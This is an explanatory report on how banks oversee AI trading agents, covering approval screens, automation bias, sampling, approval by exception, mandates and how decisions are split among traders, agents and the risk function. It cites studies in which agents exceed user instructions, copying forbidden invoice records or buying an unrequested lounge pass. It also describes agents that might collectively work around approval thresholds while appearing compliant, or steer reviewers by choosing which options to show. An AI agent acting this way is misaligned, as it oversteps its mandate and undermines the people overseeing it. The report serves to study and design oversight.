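The Citigroup trader was confirming their own order, so the case does not show that an independent reviewer would have approved it. Independent reviewers can fail too, as they did when Citibank mistakenly paid Revlon's lenders in 2020. The PRA describes an earlier incident, in May 2018, in which a separate team at Citigroup handled orders that an exchange had rejected as too large. A trader had sent matching orders to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The team saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for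 2 million shares. It had the authority to hold the purchase back, but it did not know that the matching sale had also been rejected. Its screen did not link the two orders, the trader had not mentioned them, and the team saw the rejected sale only after the market had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost US$2.7 million.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

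Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A trading firm that lets reviewers approve an order with one click but makes them write a paragraph to refuse it is probably encouraging them to approve.

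In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested approval steps by asking 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, all proposed by an agent doing office work. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied individual invoice records into a file, then asked to send it to the auditor. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file's name looked ordinary, so a reviewer could find the problem only by learning how the agent had made the file.

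Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Good actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

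Better information helped a lot, and most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions, and they refused more of the good ones. An approval screen for the futures hedge should therefore show where the duration came from as well as the number of contracts.

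These error rates may not carry over to a trading floor. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, and the analysis was exploratory. Trained staff might do better. But half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful, and a reviewer who expects one bad proposal in 50 has less reason to check each one carefully. The volunteers could also refuse without upsetting a client or a head of desk, so the experiment did not test whether people refuse when doing so is awkward.

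The evidence is mixed on whether skilled people are better at resisting an AI's wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, about 66 per cent of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76 per cent of the lay people's. People who saw no AI suggestion did better on the same questions. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias depends heavily on who takes part. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Experts given a task from their real jobs showed a much weaker bias or none.

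So a credit trader who reviews bond trades will probably catch more mistakes than volunteers do in an experiment. But a junior employee who approves hundreds of trades a day in markets he has never worked in is in much the same position as the online workers.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI advice changes people's financial choices. In the study, 400 employed South Koreans with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus for good performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio generated by AI and could revise their own. Eighty-one per cent did so, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the portfolio they had seen.

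About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive portfolio had 60 per cent in risky products and the conservative one 20 per cent, the two groups would end up roughly 15 percentage points apart. A short explanation of the advice did not detectably change how far people followed it. Neither recommendation was an error, so the experiment measures influence rather than how many mistakes people catch. In an approval step, a reviewer who edits an agent's proposal may likewise still end up close to the agent's number.

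A firm can reduce this influence by having people decide before they see the AI's answer. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this made people rely less on the AI, though participants preferred and trusted designs without this step. In the hedging example, the reviewer would first enter her own number of contracts. If she entered 224 and the agent had proposed 268, software could hold the order until somebody explained the difference. This would take longer than clicking "approve", so it suits a few large orders better than thousands of small ones. Choi's participants also chose first. The advice moved most of them, but they kept much of their original allocation.

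People stop reviewing when there is too much to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of mishaps with agents that work on users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which spared them hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. These reports cannot show how often approval fails, but they show how software can still appear to have an approval step when users are no longer effectively reviewing the agent's actions.

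### Few banks test their approval steps

Only one in five banks use tools to formally monitor how humans approve and review their generative AI, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered do so, along with two challenger banks. They track measures such as hit rates, escalations and the number of errors detected.

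The finding comes from a 2026 Risk Benchmarking study of 44 banks. The study also found that a third of banks keep no logs for generative AI models, according to Risk.net's *Model Risk* page. Without logs, a bank cannot check after a loss what the reviewer saw on screen or approved. The study covers generative AI across the banks' business, so the figures for trading desks alone could be better or worse.

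If reviewers refuse 1 per cent of an agent's proposals, the agent may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped reading. To find out which, a firm can plant errors among the real proposals, with a block that stops the planted orders from reaching the market. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60 per cent. With only 50 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent, so the firm should repeat the test regularly. It should plant both obvious errors and errors that leave the proposal looking consistent, such as the wrong duration in the hedge.

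### What approval costs

If an agent makes 2,000 proposals a day and 2 per cent are wrong, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the 40 wrong proposals stop 24 and let 16 through. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take 16.7 hours, slightly more than two people can do in an eight-hour day without a break. The numbers are illustrative, but a 60 per cent catch rate at 30 seconds per review is within the range that Hossain and colleagues observed.

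Approval pays when

loss prevented > cost of staff + cost of delay + cost of wrongly refused trades.

If reviewers cost EUR 90 an hour, the firm spends EUR 1,500 a day on their time. Suppose that waiting for approval costs an average of EUR 1 per proposal because prices move, which adds EUR 2,000. The reviewers also refuse 10 per cent of the 1,960 good proposals. If each of those 196 refusals costs EUR 20 in lost profit or repeated work, that adds EUR 3,920. The total is EUR 7,420, so each of the 24 catches has to save an average of

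EUR 7,420 ÷ 24 ≈ EUR 309.

On a bond desk, EUR 309 is very little. The 44 surplus futures in the earlier example would lose that much if yields moved against the bank by about a seventh of a basis point. For an agent that trades a few hundred euros of shares at a time, approving every order would almost certainly cost more than it saved.

The calculation overstates the benefit of approval in one respect, because it counts errors that a hard limit could have stopped almost for free. If 18 of the 24 errors were orders of the wrong size, only six would need a reviewer to catch them, and each of those catches would have to save about EUR 1,237.

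Reviewers refuse 220 proposals a day, and 196 of those refusals are mistakes. Traders would soon learn that refusals are wrong about nine times in ten and would press reviewers to reverse them. Reviewers might then reverse the correct refusals too. Bad proposals are so rare that even a fairly careful reviewer will refuse more good proposals than bad ones, so a firm that wants reviewers to refuse freely has to show them fewer good proposals.

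### Should a person approve every consequential action?

The case for requiring human approval of every consequential action is that some losses are large and irreversible, and that a person can notice a problem nobody thought to write a limit for. Naming an approver also means that someone at the firm has to explain the decision. The EUR 309 threshold supports requiring approval for any trade of significant size.

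Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consulting firm Deloitte, argue that keeping a human in the loop may be "insufficient, or even counterproductive" for AI agents. They say that having a person at every step would, in many workflows, cancel the efficiency gains that justified using the agent. They also warn that unclear explanations could lead staff to over-trust agents and rubber-stamp their work, especially when volumes are high. They suggest that banks consider having people supervise agents as they work and step in when necessary, which is known as "human on the loop".

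The two positions are closer than they sound, because Deloitte objects only to requiring approval at every step. A firm can require approval for an agent to commit money but not to look up a price. Supervision has a weakness too. Citigroup had two teams watching for problems, but the trader found the mistake before either did. Like an approver, a supervisor needs time, information, skill and freedom to act, but has to use them while the agent is already trading.

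McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a banking agent that handles customer service, while payments for the AI model make up only 20 to 25 per cent. The estimate does not cover trading. Oversight's share is high partly because the models are cheap, so it does not prove that oversight is wasteful. If a firm halved its model costs, the share would rise with no change in oversight spending. The estimate does suggest that a firm will save more by improving its review process than by choosing a cheaper model.

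Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, uses the same figure in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times). He thinks oversight should depend on the value at risk, the impact on customers, the uncertainty and whether the firm can reverse the action. He also thinks a bank should be able to say which risk each approval step reduces, though he accepts that a step may be worth keeping for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. MongoDB sells software for AI applications, but the test is sensible and does not depend on its products.

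Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, say human oversight of individual outputs is inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to make people responsible for the whole process. The Citigroup case supports this view. The trader made the mistake, but somebody else had to decide whether London needed New York's basket limit and whether a pop-up should show 18 of 711 lines.

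### Sampling and approval by exception

A firm that reviews a random tenth of the 2,000 proposals needs only 1.7 hours a day, but its reviewers see about four of the 40 wrong proposals and stop two or three. Random sampling therefore prevents few errors, though it is a good way to measure how often they occur. Over a month of 20 trading days, reviewers would examine 4,000 proposals, enough to notice if the agent had become much worse. They would miss some of the errors in their sample, so the firm has to correct its estimate of the error rate upward, using the catch rate it measures with planted errors.

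Approval by exception sends people only the proposals that software has flagged as risky or unusual. McKinsey expects banks that use agents to take on new customers to review 10 to 20 per cent of the agents' runs. Suppose a filter flags 300 of the 2,000 proposals, or 15 per cent, including 30 of the 40 wrong ones. Reviewers can then spend two minutes on each flagged proposal. Suppose this raises their catch rate to 80 per cent.

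| | Approve everything | Random tenth | Exceptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 2,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Time per day | 16.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Wrong proposals stopped, of 40 | 24 | 2 or 3 | 24 |
| Good proposals refused, at 10 per cent | 196 | About 20 | 27 |

On these assumptions, reviewing only exceptions stops as many errors as reviewing everything and takes 60 per cent of the time. It also makes refusals far more credible, because nearly half of them are now correct. The result depends on how many wrong proposals the filter flags. If it flagged only 15 of the 40, reviewers would stop 12, and the other 25 would be executed without review.

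The agent should not decide what counts as an exception, because an agent that makes a mistake may also misjudge its own risk. Goss and colleagues add that a group of agents could learn to work around approval thresholds while each step still appeared to comply with policy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of how agents seek approval, found that screening by risk is the only method said to provide strong security with little burden on users, but that no product in use had adopted it. A trading firm may have a head start because it can build risk screening on its pre-trade controls.

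### Approving the mandate instead of the order

A firm can also approve an agent's mandate in advance and then let it act alone, as it does with traders. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the most direct test of this approach, and the results were poor.

Yan had 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a US$25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

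People who approved each action blocked about 60 per cent of the seven unrequested actions, compared with about 40 per cent for those who set rules. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 11, but did not reliably save time when Yan included the time spent writing them.

The rules themselves were not the main reason for the failure. "Never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the group that had to approve every action. Having set a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this explanation. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan recruited some of the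 rule-setting group later.

Trading firms are better placed to set rules in advance than Yan's participants were. A risk manager can write a mandate in terms of instruments, quantities and prices, which software can enforce, instead of broad categories such as "spend money". She also has time to test it before the agent trades. But if the mandate tells the agent to ask whenever a trade is unusual, the decision goes back to a reviewer with 30 seconds to spare. If the risk manager already knows that the hedging agent should never sell more than 250 futures, she should make that a hard limit, so that enforcing it doesn't depend on a busy reviewer.

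## Which decisions should the trading desk keep?

A trading desk should keep decisions that depend on knowledge its traders have and an agent lacks, and decisions where an agent's errors would probably cost more than a trader's time. In the bond trade, the trader would still set the price and decide whether to hold the bond, while an agent would calculate and place most of the hedge. Desks have divided work with simpler algorithms in a similar way for years, mainly by order size.

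### Who has the knowledge

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, argue that whoever makes a decision in a firm should have the knowledge it requires. The firm can pass the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide, or give that right to whoever has the knowledge. The choice depends on the cost of passing on the knowledge, which is low for general knowledge and high for specific knowledge.

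Prices and quantities are their examples of general knowledge. The bond's recent prices and the desk's position qualify, because a data feed can bring them to an agent with almost no effort. But the trader may also know that the pension fund has two more bonds to sell next week, or that an insurer asked about this issuer in March. He could type either fact into the agent's instructions in seconds if he knew in advance that it would matter. He usually doesn't, so he would have to pass on everything he knows about his clients, most of which the agent would never use.

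Agents may make traders' knowledge easier to pass on, because they can read call notes and chat messages that older software could not use. Jensen and Meckling thought that better information technology could move decisions either up or down an organisation, depending on whose knowledge became easier to transfer. A desk can check this by having traders record, whenever they change an agent's proposal, what they knew that was missing from the agent's data. If they usually knew nothing more, the desk has less reason to keep the decision.

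The firm also has to consider whose goals the decision-maker pursues. Jensen and Meckling argue that delegating a decision to someone better informed reduces the cost of ignorance but raises the cost of conflicting objectives, and that the firm should stop delegating when the second cost rises faster than the first falls. They were writing about self-interested employees. An AI agent has no bonus to protect, but its objective can still conflict with the firm's. If the desk tells it to win more client business, for example, it can do so by bidding too much.

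### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate but sometimes knows too little to improve on the subordinate's proposal. She then does best to approve it, since she might choose something worse. In those cases the subordinate has real authority, although the boss keeps formal authority.

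Suppose an agent drafts 200 hedges a day and the trader has time to work out only 20 of them himself. He approves all 200, but the agent in effect decides the other 180. Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as two conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and both are common on trading desks.

An agent can also gain real authority by choosing which options the trader sees. Suppose it considers six ways to hedge the bond and presents two, both using futures. The trader carefully picks the better one but never considers a credit default swap, which pays out if the issuer defaults and would have covered the credit risk that futures leave open. Jim Kwiatkowski, chief executive of the bond-trading platform LTX, says AI agents are no different from a human trading assistant, according to Gestión's *La IA avanza en el mercado de bonos* (in Spanish). An assistant who prepared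 every option would have the same influence over the trader.

Traders can keep more of the real authority by setting the criteria before the agent starts searching and having it list the options it rejected. They also need time to make some decisions from the bank's own data, without the agent's help.

### How a good agent can make a trader less careful

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm that gives the final decision to either a person or an AI. The AI finds the firm's best choice with probability E. The person finds his own preferred choice with probability e, which depends on how hard he works, and that choice is worth a fraction α of the best one to the firm. Whoever lacks an answer accepts the other's. As a share of the best possible result, the firm can expect

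e × α + (1 − e) × E if the person decides,

E + (1 − E) × e × α if the AI decides.

If the person worked equally hard whether or not the AI had the final say, the firm would never lose by letting the AI decide. But the person's work matters less when the AI decides, so they are tempted to pay less attention.

Suppose an agent finds the best choice 60 per cent of the time and the trader's preferred choice is worth 90 per cent of the best one. Suppose also that effort costs the trader e²/2, his preferred choice is worth 0.6 to him, and the agent's choice is worth half that. He then finds an answer 42 per cent of the time if he has the final say, but only 24 per cent if the agent does. The firm gets

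0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.6 = 0.73 if the trader decides,

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.69 if the agent decides.

The trader should therefore decide, even though the agent's choice, when it has one, suits the firm better. Once E reaches α, which is 90 per cent here, the agent should decide, no matter how hard the trader would have worked.

Athey and colleagues also show that a more reliable AI can leave the firm worse off if people rely on it too much. In some cases, the firm would do better to use a deliberately weaker or biased AI to keep people alert. It is more sensible for a desk to have traders enter their own answers before they see the agent's.

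The model has not been tested on trading desks. It assumes that the trader knows how reliable the AI is and that the AI pursues the firm's interests, but a desk cannot yet be sure of either. It is still a useful warning against giving an agent the final say and expecting the trader to check its work as carefully as before.

### How desks divide orders now

Many bond clients ask for prices through an electronic request for quote (RFQ), which goes to several dealers at once. Coalition Greenwich (2024) found that the largest US corporate bond desks receive about 30,000 inquiries a day, or 50 a minute over a ten-hour day. That is too many for traders to answer by hand, so dealers let algorithms price and execute many trades, especially small ones in liquid bonds. Traders handle most of the large or difficult ones.

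Coalition Greenwich interviewed 26 dealers for its figures on automation (McPartland, 2024, *Corporate Bond Dealers Focus on Trade Automation*). *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (Treasury & Risk, 2026) gives more recent figures for large trades.

| US corporate bonds | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers' volume executed without human intervention, 2024 | Nearly 30 per cent overall; 57 per cent at top-tier dealers; 70 per cent at non-bank dealers | Coalition Greenwich |
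| Largest trade that Morgan Stanley's algorithm can execute, 2026 | US$12 million | Treasury & Risk |
| Volume of investment-grade trades of US$5 million or more that human traders execute | 65 per cent | Treasury & Risk |
| Algorithms' share of investment-grade RFQ volume on Tradeweb, a trading platform | About 54 per cent | Treasury & Risk |

Desks are automating larger trades. Trades above US$5 million now make up 12 per cent of the volume that Morgan Stanley's algorithm handles in investment-grade bonds, up from a couple of per cent five years ago. JPMorgan says its algorithm can handle trades five times as large as it could a few years ago, but does not disclose the limit.

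An order's difficulty depends on more than its size. In WatersTechnology's *The push for AI to unlock elusive automation in bond trading*, Vuk Magdelinic describes a fund that needs US$50 million of a bond that has traded no more than US$2 million on any day in six months. Even at US$2 million a day, the fund would need 25 trading days. Traders usually handle such orders by phone. By contrast, a trader at Allspring Global Investments executed a US$600 million trade electronically in under an hour in March 2026, Treasury & Risk reports. That was a portfolio trade, which combines many securities, so its total is a poor measure of how hard each one was to trade.

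Other markets have similar arrangements. Tradeweb's automated tool lets clients set rules in advance for trading exchange-traded funds (ETFs). The number of trades above 100,000 shares made through the tool rose by 95 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to Markets Media's *Automated ETF Execution Grows at Tradeweb*.

LTX added an agent to its bond-trading application in June 2026. Gestión reports that a trader can, for example, tell it to complete an order if someone offers at least US$5 million of a ten-year industrial bond with a rating of BBB or better and a spread (the extra yield over a benchmark) of at least 85 basis points. The trader has in effect written a small mandate. Most of the other systems discussed here are conventional algorithms with years of results behind them, and an agent built on a language model does not have the record to justify the same limits.

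### A size threshold

A desk can work out how large an order to delegate by comparing the agent's extra errors with the cost of a trader's time. Let S be the size of the order, d the agent's error rate minus the trader's, m the share of the order that an error costs, and k the cost of having a trader handle it. The agent's extra errors cost an average of d × m × S per order, so the desk should delegate when

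d × m × S < k, or S < k ÷ (d × m).

Suppose a trader who costs EUR 120 an hour spends 20 minutes on an order, so k is EUR 40. If the agent makes one more error than the trader in every 200 orders and each error costs 2 per cent of the order, the threshold is

EUR 40 ÷ (0.005 × 0.02) = EUR 400,000.

At EUR 25 million, the size of the bond trade, the agent's extra errors would cost an average of EUR 2,500, far more than the EUR 40 saved. If Morgan Stanley used this formula with a US$40 handling cost and the same 2 per cent loss per error, its US$12 million limit would imply only one extra error in 6,000 orders. A bank that automates trades of that size probably has a much more accurate algorithm, or expects to lose much less on each error.

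If the agent makes no more errors than the trader, the formula sets no upper limit. The desk might still want one, because three kinds of risk don't show up in an average.

Some errors cost far more than 2 per cent of the order. Citigroup's trader meant to hedge US$58 million, and the firm lost US$48 million, or 83 per cent of the intended order. If one error in 100 cost 83 per cent and the rest cost 2 per cent, the average would rise to 2.81 per cent and the threshold would fall to about EUR 285,000. Hard limits can prevent many such losses, so a desk with good limits can reasonably set a higher threshold.

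Errors also cost more in illiquid bonds, because the desk must accept a worse price to exit an unwanted position. If an error costs 6 per cent instead of 2, the threshold falls to about EUR 133,000. The percentage lost also tends to rise with order size, so doubling an order can more than double the loss.

Errors can also happen together. Suppose the agent handles 200 orders a day, each just under EUR 400,000. If its errors are independent, it makes about one extra error a day, costing EUR 8,000. If they all come from one fault that affects every order on one day in 200, the average is still EUR 8,000 a day, but the desk loses EUR 1.6 million on that day. It might lose more, because reversing 200 trades at once would push prices against it. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports that high-frequency trading algorithms act in a more correlated way than people do. A desk therefore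 needs a limit on the agent's total trading as well as on each order.

### The desk's decisions in the bond trade

#### The quote

A trader should set the EUR 25 million bid because of its size and the trade-off it involves. *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms* (2025) describes how dealers answering an RFQ weigh the chance of winning against the expected profit and the risk of holding the bond. Suppose the trader expects to resell the bond at 99.60. A bid of 99.40 has a 40 per cent chance of winning and would earn EUR 50,000 if it won, while a bid of 99.45 has a 60 per cent chance and would earn EUR 37,500.

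| Bid | Expected profit, ignoring the risk of holding the bond | Expected profit if that risk is worth EUR 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.40 | 0.4 × 50,000 = EUR 20,000 | 0.4 × 35,000 = EUR 14,000 |
| 99.45 | 0.6 × 37,500 = EUR 22,500 | 0.6 × 22,500 = EUR 13,500 |

The higher bid is better until the desk counts the risk of holding the bond. If the agent supplies the EUR 15,000 estimate and the trader only chooses between the two bids, the agent has most of the real authority over the price. The trader should therefore set that figure himself, though an agent can collect recent prices and estimate the chance of winning.

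The desk can automate small quotes in liquid bonds, but when it measures the agent's errors, it should allow for clients being more likely to accept overpriced bids. A bid that is too low usually loses the trade, while one that is too high will probably win it. Suppose the desk wins a fifth of its RFQs and assumes that clients will accept the same share of its overpriced bids. It would then set the size limit for automated quotes at EUR 2 million. If clients accepted all the overpriced bids, the right limit would be EUR 400,000.

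#### Holding the bond

The trader should also decide whether to keep the bond or sell it quickly, within the risk function's limits. That depends on which clients might want the bond and how the company's credit is likely to change. An agent can search the desk's records for recent buyers and report news about the company. But the trader may know from conversations which clients are interested, and neither of them has a reliable formula for predicting the company's credit.

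When the trader buys the bond, he should also write down the price or date at which he will reconsider. Otherwise he may keep a losing position because he doesn't want to admit that the bid was a mistake.

#### Choosing the hedge

The trader should decide which risks to keep, including whether to hedge against weaker credit as well as rising interest rates. Once he has chosen to hedge only the interest rate risk with German government bond futures, an agent can calculate the number of contracts. Separate software should repeat the calculation from the bank's own records, and the trader should explain any difference before anyone sends an order.

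#### Sending the hedge orders

An agent can send the futures orders without approval. At a price of 117.50, the 224 contracts have a face exposure of about EUR 26 million, far above the EUR 400,000 threshold. But that threshold was based on an error costing 2 per cent, and a futures trade is much easier to reverse than a corporate bond trade. Suppose the agent sells 44 contracts too many and buys them back at prices that are worse by EUR 20 per contract. The error costs EUR 880. If yields move one basis point against the bank before the agent buys them back, the cost rises by EUR 2,200 to EUR 3,080. At one extra error in 200 orders, that averages about EUR 15 per order, less than the EUR 40 cost of the trader's time.

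Approval would also delay the hedge. WatersTechnology reports that US dealers already have tools to offset a corporate bond's interest rate risk immediately with a Treasury trade.

The calculation assumes that hard limits allow the agent only to sell the chosen future, up to a set number of contracts. If the agent bought 224 contracts by mistake, the bank would be 448 contracts away from its intended hedge. EU rules also still require the trader to monitor the agent.

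### Promises to clients

Traders make promises that an order system does not record. The pension fund might ask the trader to keep his bid open for half an hour while its committee meets. If yields rise by one basis point in that time, the fund can still sell at the old price, and the bank loses EUR 11,180. If yields fall, the fund can sell to someone else. The bank can't hedge the bond safely because it doesn't know whether the fund will sell.

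A trader may make that promise to keep a good client, or because he expects to see the fund's next two bonds first. The benefit may come months later, in another trade, so the size threshold does not account for it. An agent should therefore have no authority to keep a price open beyond a standard time, offer future business or tell one client what another is doing.

Agents that negotiate with clients make this harder to enforce, because they can make a promise in ordinary language. In the Treasury trade between BNY and Microsoft, BNY's system recorded the agents' messages, the control checks and the human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*. That record would help settle a dispute over what an agent had promised, but limiting the terms an agent can send would prevent the dispute. Laide Majiyagbe, BNY's head of markets, told Bloomberg in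 a report carried by The Business Times that the bank was not suggesting human negotiation would disappear. She sees a place for agents between human negotiation and electronic trading.

### New products

For a new product, the desk does not know the agent's error rate. If the agent completes n trades without an error, the desk can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ n. Showing that it is below 0.5 per cent at that confidence would take 600 trades without an error, or nearly six years for a product that trades twice a week.

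Until the desk has enough evidence, traders should price and execute trades in the new product while the agent gathers information. Traders should also decide whether a product counts as new. A bond that the issuer can repay early may look like an ordinary bond in a data feed, but the agent's usual duration figure could be badly wrong for it.

### Stressed markets

In a market crisis, agents are likely to make more errors and each one costs more. A trader's time is also worth more. If the agent's extra error rate and the cost of an error both triple and the cost of a trader's time doubles, the threshold becomes

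EUR 80 ÷ (0.015 × 0.06) ≈ EUR 89,000.

Evidence on how automated bond trading performs under stress is mixed. Gestión reports that bond-trading bots fell short in past turbulence, but gives no figures. Tradeweb (2026), which earns money from electronic trading, says most of its clients keep using automation when volatility rises. Both accounts could be true, because a client can keep sending automatic requests while the dealer's algorithm prices them badly.

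A desk that receives 50 requests a minute can't give them all to traders. It can lower the size threshold, bid less for bonds to allow for the extra risk, and stop quoting bonds whose prices it no longer trusts. Traders can then spend their time on the large positions and the clients who most need a price. According to Gestión, Barclays also warns that agents reacting to the same signals could all sell at once. A trader who recognises this can wait, but waiting could be a mistake, so the trader's judgement needs testing too.

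### When traders should not overrule the agent

Keeping a decision with traders can lose money if they overrule good proposals. Most of the evidence comes from outside trading. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews several studies and concludes that people typically misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice, rejecting accurate recommendations and accepting inaccurate ones. According to *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), whether people accept advice depends largely on their confidence in their own decisions, so a trader who is confident but wrong may reject a good proposal.

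*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, is more favourable to human judgement. Advisers got information from students that the algorithm lacked and used it to choose better ways to help. This fits Jensen and Meckling's argument, since a person's judgement adds most when he has knowledge that is hard to pass on. A trader who has just spoken to the pension fund has such knowledge, unlike one who merely dislikes the agent's number.

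There is little evidence from trading, and most of it compares people with algorithms without following what happens when a trader overrules one. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) describes a 2001 IBM study in which two trading algorithms consistently beat people in laboratory markets. Such markets leave out the client relationships that give traders much of their advantage.

*Enhancing Forex Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) cites research in which algorithms largely avoided the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning positions too early and keep losing ones too long. It also cites evidence that algorithms do better in volatile or falling markets, while funds run by people may do better in rising ones. That is a reason not to assume that a trader should take over whenever markets become turbulent. But these algorithms were not language-model agents, and the language-model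 agents that Barton and colleagues studied had trouble closing positions.

A desk can measure its own traders by recording the agent's proposal whenever someone replaces it, then comparing the two results. Suppose a good override saves EUR 3,000 on average and a bad one costs EUR 2,000. Overriding pays only if traders are right more than

2,000 ÷ (3,000 + 2,000) = 40 per cent of the time.

If the traders are right in 35 of 100 cases, the desk loses EUR 25,000 by using its own judgement. It should then compare the cases where the trader named a fact missing from the agent's data with those where the trader only disagreed. If only the first group makes money, the desk should require such a fact before a trader can replace a proposal. Traders should still be free to stop an agent without first giving a reason, because having to give one could make them hesitate while a small error grows.

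## Which decisions should the risk function keep?

The risk function should have named people decide what the limits are and when the desk may exceed one. Software can check trades against the limits, and both software and people need the power to stop trading. An AI agent that works for the risk function can help with all of this, but it should only be able to make the controls stricter.

### Four powers over the desk

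In the bond trade, the risk function set a limit of EUR 100 million on how much of one issuer's debt the desk may own. The desk also has a soft limit of EUR 90 million. It holds EUR 72 million and wants to buy another EUR 25 million. Someone has to check the trade by adding these amounts and comparing the total, EUR 97 million, with both limits. A risk manager can then decide whether to grant an exception to the soft limit. The risk function can also stop the desk, or the desk's agent, from trading.

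| Power | What the risk function's agent may do | Why the desk's agent may not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Propose figures; lower a limit within a range that people have chosen | It could give itself more room |
| Granting exceptions | Gather the facts for a risk manager | It would initiate and ratify the same trade |
| Checking trades against limits | Reject or flag trades that the automatic controls have passed | The same error could affect both the trade and the check |
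| Stopping trading | Stop an agent, but not restart it | It may not recognise that it is malfunctioning |

The desk's agent should still be able to stop itself. The firm just can't rely on it to do so.

An agent can do the calculations behind a limit, such as estimating how likely an issuer is to default and how much the bank would lose. If the bank held EUR 100 million of a company's debt and lost 60 per cent of the face value in a default, it would lose EUR 60 million. But whether the bank should risk that much on one company depends on how much its board and shareholders are willing to lose, which is a choice that an agent cannot derive from the data.

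The risk function could reasonably let an agent adjust limits during the day, because a bond can become hard to sell long before a committee meets. It could allow the agent to lower the issuer limit to anything between EUR 60 million and EUR 100 million. If the agent chose EUR 60 million, though, the desk's existing EUR 72 million holding would exceed the limit without any trade, and selling EUR 12 million of bonds in a falling market could make matters worse. The lower limit should therefore block new purchases but not force sales. A person should decide when to raise it again, because an agent that raises a limit on bad data can let the desk take on a position that the bank never agreed to, whereas lowering one by mistake loses the desk some business.

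It is harder to decide who should approve exceptions to risk limits. People are not obviously better than software at refusing them, because traders can put pressure on a risk manager but not on software. JPMorgan's losses in 2012 are evidence both for and against leaving these decisions to people.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least US$6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The traders worked in the bank's chief investment office, which invested its spare deposits, and one of them held positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale. The main official account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

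One measure of the office's risk was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of US$100 million at 95 per cent confidence, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

The office breached a key risk measure and then adopted an alternative, according to The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*. The new VaR model halved the calculated risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *A 3,000 Word, 48-Point Analysis Of The Whale Trade Investigation*.

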